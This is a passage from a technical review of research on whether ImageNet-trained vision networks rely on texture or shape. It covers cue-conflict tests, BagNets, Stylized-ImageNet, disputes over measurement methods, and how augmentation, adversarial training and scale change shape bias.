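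Here $F_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, $G$ records which features occur together but not where. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features roughly match the object's at each position and its $G$ roughly matches the texture's. If the object is a cat and the texture is elephant skin, the result has a cat's contours, with elephant skin covering both the cat and the background.

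Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis used the other 1,200.

People saw each image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions asked for the category they saw and said there was no right or wrong answer. Only ten of the study's 97 participants took this main version of the test. The full group completed 48,560 trials in nine experiments.

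The score is the shape bias, which is the share of images labelled by shape among those labelled by either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network labels 200 of the 1,200 images by shape and 600 by texture, and gives the other 400 a label that matches neither. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the score leaves out those 400 images. Leaving them out matters because Geirhos and colleagues found that many of the images were hard for people and networks alike.

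### What people and networks answered

| Observer | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks favoured texture, although AlexNet was close to even. For one picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's three most probable labels were Indian elephant, indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. It gave the same three labels in the same order for a picture of elephant skin alone.

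Beyond these four designs, Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias toward texture in a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one, and in a network trained on a collection of photographs other than ImageNet. Another ten people, instructed to ignore shape and choose the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

In another control experiment, 32 people and the same networks labelled silhouettes filled with another category's texture. People again relied on shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Researchers still dispute how much the main result depends on the way the images were made. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), for instance, argues that the design may have pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

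The figures in the table describe networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Researchers still use the formula, but some later models rely mainly on shape, including those in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

### Classifying from small patches

One possible reason for the bias is that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with networks that cannot use the arrangement of an image's parts. They altered a ResNet-50 so that each of its final features depends on one small square patch, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, of an image 224 pixels wide. The resulting BagNet scores every patch separately for every class and averages the scores:

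$$\text{score}_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot \phi(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches, $\phi$ turns it into a list of 2,048 features, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. Reordering the patches doesn't change the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

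With 33-pixel patches, the BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet, meaning that the correct label was among its five most probable for 87.6% of the photographs. With 17-pixel patches, its accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

The patches that counted most included parts of objects as well as textures. The BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on them. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose for photographs holding one up. The BagNets therefore show that small local cues, whether textures or parts of objects, are enough for high accuracy.

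A BagNet's success shows what the benchmark requires, but not how other networks reach their scores. A BagNet's design forces it to ignore how the parts of an image are arranged, while an ordinary ResNet-50 is free to use that arrangement as well. Networks can reach similar scores in different ways, just as two students can get similar marks on a multiple-choice test when one understands the subject and the other has memorised key words. To find out what another network uses, researchers have to test that network.

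Brendel and Bethge did some of these tests. They scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local statistics but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNet and DenseNet designs, so they also covered parts of each photograph. In a BagNet, the effect of covering several well-separated parts together is exactly the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks, which seem to combine information from distant parts of the image. The evidence that ordinary networks work like BagNets is therefore fairly good for VGG-16 and weaker for its successors.

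### Taking the texture away

If networks rely on texture because it helps them classify ImageNet images, training on images with uninformative textures should change their preference. Geirhos and colleagues built such a collection, Stylized-ImageNet, by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur roughly keeps its shape, but its fur may turn into brushstrokes that don't help identify it. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not score well on that test just by getting used to one technique.

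The new images were much harder to classify from local cues. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on them, and one with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than the network's design. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* supports this, reporting that convolutional networks trained on images with conflicting cues learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

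The effects on accuracy and robustness depended on how Geirhos and colleagues used the stylised images. In the table, ImageNet accuracy counts only the network's first choice, and the detection score measures how well a system built on the network locates objects in a separate set of photographs. Corruption error, where lower is better, averages the network's errors over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

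| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The paper's full title includes the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", but the network with the 81% shape bias, in the second row of the table, was 16 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network and had a slightly worse corruption error. It did better on a separate set of distortions, including noise, low contrast and the removal of coarse structure, but worse on blurred images. The clear gains in the table come from training on both collections.

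Those gains may not be due to shape at all. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet classes with several kinds of altered image. One kind was the edge map, a line drawing that a program extracts from a photograph, keeping the contours and removing all texture. They counted how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network labelled by shape and how many by texture.

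| Images added to or mixed into training | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but did not make the network more robust. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than either the network trained with stylised photographs or the one trained with edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the stronger shape bias is a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats the idea that shape bias makes networks robust as only a hypothesis.

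Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks learn about shape but make little use of it. They took a network trained only on photographs, froze its filters, and used stylised images to adjust only the numbers that scale and shift the strength of its features. The number of cue-conflict images it labelled by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Since the filters had not changed, the information about shape must already have been available.

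### Parts of a contour and the whole shape

A network can label an object using only part of its shape. The contour of a pointed ear, for example, might be enough to suggest "cat". In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested this independently of Geirhos and colleagues.

They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19. The network gave the texture's label a higher probability for 23 images and the shape's label for 17. The shape's label was more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The network's first choice matched the shape for only five images and the texture for only four. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up, summarises the networks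 as classifying by texture, a stronger claim than these counts support.

VGG-19's first choice was also wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. It did better with plain black silhouettes, placing the correct label in its top five for 20 of them. Its mistakes suggested that it was using short stretches of contour. For example, it mistook a bear drawn with straightened edges for a warplane rather than for another four-legged animal.

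To test this, Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of each of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. In one version, they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge. Ten people saw each version for one second.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19: correct label in top five | People: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
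| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% |

For the jagged versions, the network often gave labels for curly-haired dogs such as poodles, probably because the edges looked like fur. People responded strikingly differently, but six silhouettes are too few to support the paper's conclusion that such networks "do not appear to represent global shape at all". Baker and colleagues note that a network may contain information about shape that other cues outweigh. They suspected that no training would get these networks to classify by global shape alone. The results on Stylized-ImageNet are some evidence against this, because the full ResNet-50 did far better there than BagNets limited to small patches.

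### New objects and natural photographs

Psychologists tested children for a preference for shape long before anyone tested networks. From about the age of two, a child who learns that a solid object is called a "dax" tends to use the word for other objects of the same shape, even if their colour and texture differ. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted this test for networks. Each trial has three images: an object, another with the same shape, and another with the same texture. They compared the network's internal features for the three images, rather than its labels, and recorded which of the two matches was closer to the first object. The test can therefore use shapes and textures that belong to no category the network has learned.

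One study combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures on a white background, which gave 256 new objects and 57,600 possible trials. Most of the models matched objects by shape when the objects were small. This preference generally weakened as the objects got larger, and some models favoured texture at the largest sizes. When the objects appeared at random positions, an untrained ResNet-50 chose at about chance, while one trained on ImageNet chose the shape match more often. Training on ImageNet therefore made this network more sensitive to unfamiliar shapes, even though it also led the network to favour texture in the cue-conflict test.

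The models relied on shape more often when Tartaglini and colleagues used familiar categories and removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images. A network's preference therefore depends on the objects and how they are presented, as well as on its training.

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) studied how texture influences the way networks classify natural photographs. They gave a ResNet-50 362,880 artificial images of 56 named textures, such as "striped" and "fluffy", and recorded which object labels it assigned. Some links were unsurprising, such as "waffled" with waffle irons, but the network also linked "paisley" with aprons. To find the texture in a photograph, they compared the network's output for the photograph with its typical output for each texture and chose the closest match. They then identified the most common texture in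 each class. Depending on the model, networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with their class's most common texture than on other photographs.

Hoak and colleagues also examined natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that networks confidently mislabel. More than 90% of these had a texture other than the usual one for their true class. The researchers take this mismatch as an explanation of the errors.

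However, the method itself produces part of this result. If a network mislabels a photograph of a bird as a honeycomb, its output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method is likely to find a honeycombed texture in the photograph whatever caused the mistake. As a check, ten graduate students chose the best match for each photograph from four named textures. They agreed with the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The method does detect some visible textures, but how much they affect accuracy remains uncertain.

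### How a texture differs from a non-robust feature

People often discuss texture bias and non-robust features together because both involve small-scale patterns, but the two are different. A texture is a uniform region of an image, while a feature is non-robust if a change within the perturbation budget can break its correlation with the label. Replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin changes the image far more than that budget normally allows, and anyone can see the difference.

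A feature can be non-robust, texture-based, or both. A tiny perturbation can't remove a texture as bold as zebra stripes, but it might remove a faint weave in cloth. The slightly darker bottom row of pixels in the imaginary ship photographs would be non-robust but not a texture. If Springer and colleagues are right that many non-robust features respond to details such as the texture of a dog's nose, the overlap may be large.

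People can usually see and name textures. In the study by Geirhos and colleagues, five people recognised almost all of the 48 texture images when these were shown on their own. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people agree about texture images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was 0.80 for a new set of clean texture images, but only 0.29 for the textures in the cue-conflict images. People may therefore have missed some of the textures in the original test, but not because they are unable to recognise textures in general.

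The cue-conflict test measures which of two familiar cues a network follows when they disagree. The result is evidence that networks weight shared concepts differently from humans, which is the mildest way a visual ontology can differ from ours. A direct translator asked what in the picture counted towards "elephant" could answer "the wrinkled grey skin", and a person could check this by looking, but it could give no such answer for the panda labelled as a gibbon.

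## Disputes over how to measure texture and shape reliance

A translator that explains a network's label "elephant" by pointing to wrinkled grey skin is right only if the skin's texture produced the label. Several research groups doubt that the cue-conflict test can establish this. Some argue that its images favour texture, others that conflicting cues reveal little about how networks classify ordinary photographs. Their own tests also give conflicting results. Depending on the method, a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet seems to rely mostly on texture, mostly on shape, or about equally on both.

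### Preference and reliance

A network can prefer one cue and rely on the other. Its preference is the cue it follows when shape and texture point to different labels, while its reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when that cue is missing from otherwise ordinary photographs.

Suppose a network gives points to each label and outputs the label with the most. The object's shape is clear in every photograph and gives the correct label 2 points. Half of the photographs also contain a distinctive texture, which gives the correct label 3 more. The strongest wrong label always gets 1 point. The correct label therefore gets either 2 or 5 points, so the network is always right on ordinary photographs.

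| Test images | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs without texture | Correct label 2, wrong label 1 | 100% correct |
| Photographs without shape | Correct label 3 or 0, wrong label 1 | 50% correct |
| Shape of one class, distinctive texture of another | Texture's label 3, shape's label 2 | Shape bias of 0% |

The cue-conflict test would class this network as completely biased towards texture, even though removing all texture would not reduce its accuracy and removing shape would halve it. Geirhos and colleagues used only textures that all four of their networks recognised, so their test can't show how often texture helps networks recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

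### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background to white in steps and measured the effect with their matching test, which compares a network's internal features. With the background texture at full strength, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in 2% of trials. On a white background it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and the vision transformers chose shape 70 to 80% of the time, but an untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape. Some of the effect may have come from overlapping pixels, because the matching shapes sat in the same place. A preference for shape remained when the researchers moved the objects to random positions.

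*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) kept the original scoring and changed only the images. All the results below come from the same trained ResNet-50.

| Cue-conflict images | Shape bias | Images labelled by either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
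| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its contours, so shrinking an object weakens its texture more than its shape. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested texture-filled silhouettes on white backgrounds and still found a preference for texture, though a weaker one. Wolff and Wolff point out that silhouettes lose the contours inside an object's outline, whereas style transfer preserves them.

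They also trained small networks on artificial images that each contained two of ten simple features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. When the two features pointed to different classes, the networks tended to classify the image by the one that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preference. A feature also lost influence if its colour varied, if it resembled another feature, or if it was missing from some training images of its class. Once Wolff and Wolff controlled for size and these kinds of noise, the networks had no general preference for texture, shape or colour.

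Pixel counts are harder to apply to photographs. On the white backgrounds, the ResNet-50 favoured shape even though the texture still covered the whole object and the shape consisted largely of thin contours. The background also can't explain why people and networks differed in the original test, since both saw the same images and 95.9% of people's answers that matched either cue still followed the shape.

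The way people gave their answers may also have affected the human result. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues note that people clicked icons showing each category's silhouette. Someone unsure what to choose might have looked for the icon with a matching outline. Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their own study but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

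People may also have chosen shape because they couldn't make out the texture. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each cue-conflict image, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. This is another possible explanation for why people in an earlier control still mostly chose the shape after Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it.

Another objection is that the textures contain shapes. The "clock texture" came from a photograph of many clocks on display, so a network that labels it "clock" could be responding to small round dials. Kim and colleagues tested for this by comparing which categories networks recognised in different kinds of image. Accuracy on the shape cues correlated mainly with accuracy on line drawings, and little with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cues correlated to some extent with accuracy on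 pure shape images, as one would expect if some of the textures contained contours.

### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network gets 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures right, and another gets 8% and 2%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise simply because it gets worse at recognising texture.

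The usual scoring also considers only the test's own categories, although ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image, and the test covers only cats and dogs, the scoring counts "cat" as its answer. With the full set of labels, Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks gave the shape's label for an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture's label for 21%, so about three-quarters of their first choices matched neither cue. Restricting the labels to the test's categories raised the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30%.

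### Showing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with separate images for shape and texture. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The shape images are white contours on black. For the texture images, the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. Each category has 300 source photographs, for a total of 6,000.

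Sixty-six people viewed the new images, and 22 viewed the cue-conflict images. People agreed almost perfectly about the new shape images (0.98, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for the cue-conflict shapes. The gap was wider for textures, at 0.80 against 0.29. Convolutional networks also did much better on the new images, correctly identifying 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures over the full set of labels.

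To score a network, Kim and colleagues find the position of the correct label in its ranking of all the labels and average the reciprocals:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the position of the correct label for image $i$. A correct label in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2 and in hundredth place as 1/100. Shape and texture each get a separate score, so a network can do well on both or badly on both.

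| Network | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary and stylised images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, Euclidean budget 5 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

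On cue-conflict images, 78% of the ordinary ResNet-50's answers that match either cue follow texture, yet the network is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture when they are presented separately. The adversarially trained network has more than three times the ordinary ResNet-50's shape bias but is less sensitive to both shape and texture, so shape bias can be a misleading measure of sensitivity to shape.

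These scores don't measure preference or reliance, because the cues never compete and the images are far from ordinary photographs. Comparing the two scores also assumes that the shape and texture images are equally hard, but people got 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures right. With less distinctive categories, the benchmark no longer detected the effects of training methods meant to encourage the use of shape. Kim and colleagues had treated its detection of those effects as evidence that their benchmark works and that rival ones don't, which assumes that the training does make networks better at recognising shape.

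### Local and global shape

Measurements of shape reliance depend on what counts as shape. A contour drawing of an hourglass shows its overall form, but it also contains many short curves that a network could recognise one at a time. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested overall form alone, using pairs of pictures that an image generator made from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, a network can't tell them apart by counting local features.

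A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. Among 86 trained models, BagNets scored near chance, while the best models approached human performance. One vision transformer with 76% ImageNet accuracy scored 24%, while another with 75% accuracy, trained to match pictures with text, scored 78%.

Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images, but had little or no effect on this score. The stylised training that increased sensitivity to contour drawings in Kim and colleagues' test may have taught networks to use contours without teaching them much about how the parts fit together. Across all the models, shape bias and the new score correlated at 0.64, so shape bias accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the ability to recognise overall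 form.

### Removing information from photographs

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly by removing one kind of information at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

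Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from the 16 category names or a "not clear" button. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table gives the accuracy of people and networks as a share of their accuracy on the original pictures.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
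| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained on captioned images | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and suggest that the cue-conflict test made this reliance look like a texture bias. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. The exceptions included zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which have unusually distinctive surface patterns.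 But networks of the same design relied much more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained them on satellite and aerial images.

The comparison between people and networks is easier to interpret than the comparison between cues, because people and networks saw the same altered pictures. When the pictures had no texture, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. This is evidence that the network relies on texture more than people do.

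Shuffling removes shape, but it also creates false edges where the squares meet. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from a shuffled picture over the unshuffled original. For the basic ResNet-50 and an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone cut accuracy to 54% of its normal level, while full shuffling cut it to 7%. The lines thus account for up to half the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours.

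The operations also differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much fine detail (texture) and edge structure (shape) survived each one, with 1 meaning no change. At settings close to those in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. The network may have lost more accuracy from shuffling simply because it damaged the images more.

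### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argue that low-level scores such as these can't put different operations on a common scale. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, although the object is no harder to recognise. They propose measuring how much harder an operation makes it to separate the categories.

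Their measure, the Semantic Degradation Index, starts by describing each photograph with a fixed set of statistics about its coarse and fine detail, taken over the whole picture and over smaller regions. Standard statistical methods then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. Each picture becomes a point in the resulting space, and the categories form clusters. The separation is

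$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the centres of the clusters are and $S_W$ how widely the pictures scatter around their own centres. The index compares this value for altered and unaltered pictures:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring reduces $J$ from 2 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. By this measure, another distortion that scores 0.25 removes the same amount of information about the categories, so any difference in a network's accuracy between the two distortions should reflect what the network relies on.

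Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly. They varied the strength of both and compared conditions with similar index values. All five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

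The reversal may come mainly from the choice of operations rather than from matching the damage. At one fixed setting of each operation, before any matching, four of the five networks already kept less accuracy after blur than after distortion. The averages across all five were 68% after blur and 72% after distortion. Burgert and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, so the switch from cutting pictures up to bending them probably matters more. Bending keeps neighbouring parts together, and a warped ear may still be easy to recognise.

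Blur doesn't isolate texture either, because it softens contours along with surfaces. In Jiang and colleagues' measurements, their example blur reduced one of the two shape scores to 0.57. Some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from the loss of fine contours.

The index also depends on the statistics it uses. Two operations that damage those statistics equally may do unequal damage to the information that a network or a person uses. Jiang and colleagues also started with as many as 512 numbers per picture, then used the same 800 photographs both to choose the combinations that best separated the categories and to measure that separation. This probably exaggerates how well separated the unaltered categories are, and the effect of the exaggeration may differ between blur and distortion. They report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but accept that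 their conclusion holds only for the operations, models, photographs and statistics they used.

### Which claims depend on the method

All these methods provide evidence that ordinary ImageNet-trained convolutional networks use texture. The networks can recognise surfaces shown without an outline, and they lose accuracy when fine surface detail is removed. The tests also indicate that these networks respond to contours, and that the balance between the two cues varies with the network and its training. Fewer studies provide evidence that networks depend on small-scale detail more than people do, but they include both a conflict test and a removal test.

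The claim that texture matters *more* than shape is much less secure. In the cue-conflict test, a white background alone reverses the result for the same network. In the removal tests, which cue appears to matter more depends on whether researchers cut pictures up or bend them. The claim that shape matters more is no more secure, because it rests on an operation that adds false edges and does more damage than the filter it is compared with. A higher shape bias also does not show that a network has become better at recognising shape, since adversarial training raises the bias but barely changes how well networks recognise overall form.

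Part of the dispute is about where texture ends and local shape begins. A wrinkle in an elephant's skin is a short contour, and many wrinkles together make a texture. Burgert and colleagues count fine surface detail as texture and the contours of parts as local shape, but no filter removes one and leaves the other intact. A translator could report, without settling this question, that the network had responded to a patch of fine, branching dark lines on grey, and a person could find that patch in the picture.

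## How scale, training and blur change shape bias

Kim and colleagues, among others, have shown that the shape-bias score has serious flaws, but most studies still report it, and models' scores have risen greatly. A standard ResNet-50 scores about 20% and people score 96%, while an image generator turned into a classifier has scored 99%. If texture bias were a sign of a non-human ontology, this rise should mean that the models' categories have become more like ours, but whether it does depends on what caused it.

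### Cropping, colour and noise

Stylized-ImageNet had shown that unusual training images can reverse a network's preference for texture over shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) looked for causes of that preference in ordinary training, starting with augmentation, which randomly alters training photographs to add variety. The usual method cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat photograph may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline, which makes texture the more dependable clue. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in three other network designs.

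They then changed the appearance of half the training images. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
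| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to three-quarters of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, while the share of images that the network labelled by either cue stayed at about 60%, so the rise in shape bias wasn't due merely to worse recognition of textures. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the settings of the training algorithm. Some augmentations didn't increase shape bias. Rotating pictures by a quarter or half turn, for example, left the score at 19.4%.

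### Objective and architecture

The training objective had a smaller effect. In this comparison, a ResNet-50 with ordinary supervised training had a shape bias of 21.9%. Training the network to predict how far an image had been rotated gave 32.3%, and a contrastive method called SimCLR gave 37.0%. But SimCLR also distorts colours and blurs images during training, and a supervised network trained with the same augmentation reached 40.4%. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) likewise attributes SimCLR's unusual resistance to noise and low contrast to its augmentation rather than to its training without labels.

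Hermann and colleagues found that architecture had little effect on shape bias when they kept training the same. Replacing a ResNet-50's convolutions with a local form of self-attention changed its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. They also tested three networks modelled on the primate visual system, which had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Of these, the network with a shape bias of 20.3% best matched recordings from primate brains. However, the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues found that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks.

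Hermann and colleagues also found direct evidence that texture-biased networks represent shape. They froze networks trained on ordinary photographs and fitted linear classifiers to their internal activity, one to identify the shape in a cue-conflict image and another to identify the texture. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. The classifiers identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from the corresponding layer of a ResNet-50. Yet the ResNet-50 itself labelled only 16.3% of such images by shape. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, so the final stages seem to discard some shape information.

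These results are encouraging for translation because a reporter attached to the middle of the network could report the cat's outline even when the network bases its label on the elephant's skin. The reporter would still have to identify which of the two produced the label, since a property that a classifier can read from the network's activity may not affect its decision.

### Adversarial training

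Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 networks with different strengths of adversarial training. Shape bias rose with every increase in strength, and the most strongly trained network had a higher shape bias than nearly any other model in the study. This is roughly what we would expect if small perturbations can erase fine surface detail more easily than large contours, since the network would then have to rely on the contours.

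In other respects the same networks became less like people. Random distortions, unlike deliberate ones, hurt their accuracy more as adversarial training got stronger, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Kim and colleagues measured low sensitivity to shape in such a network, which fits this pattern. Adversarial training changes which cue a network follows when cues conflict, but it doesn't give the network a person's ability to recognise a shape in unfamiliar conditions.

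### More data and larger models

The five adversarially trained networks were among 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues compared with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The models had learned from one million to one billion images, and training set size affected accuracy on the altered pictures more than architecture did. Several models trained on very large collections outperformed people.

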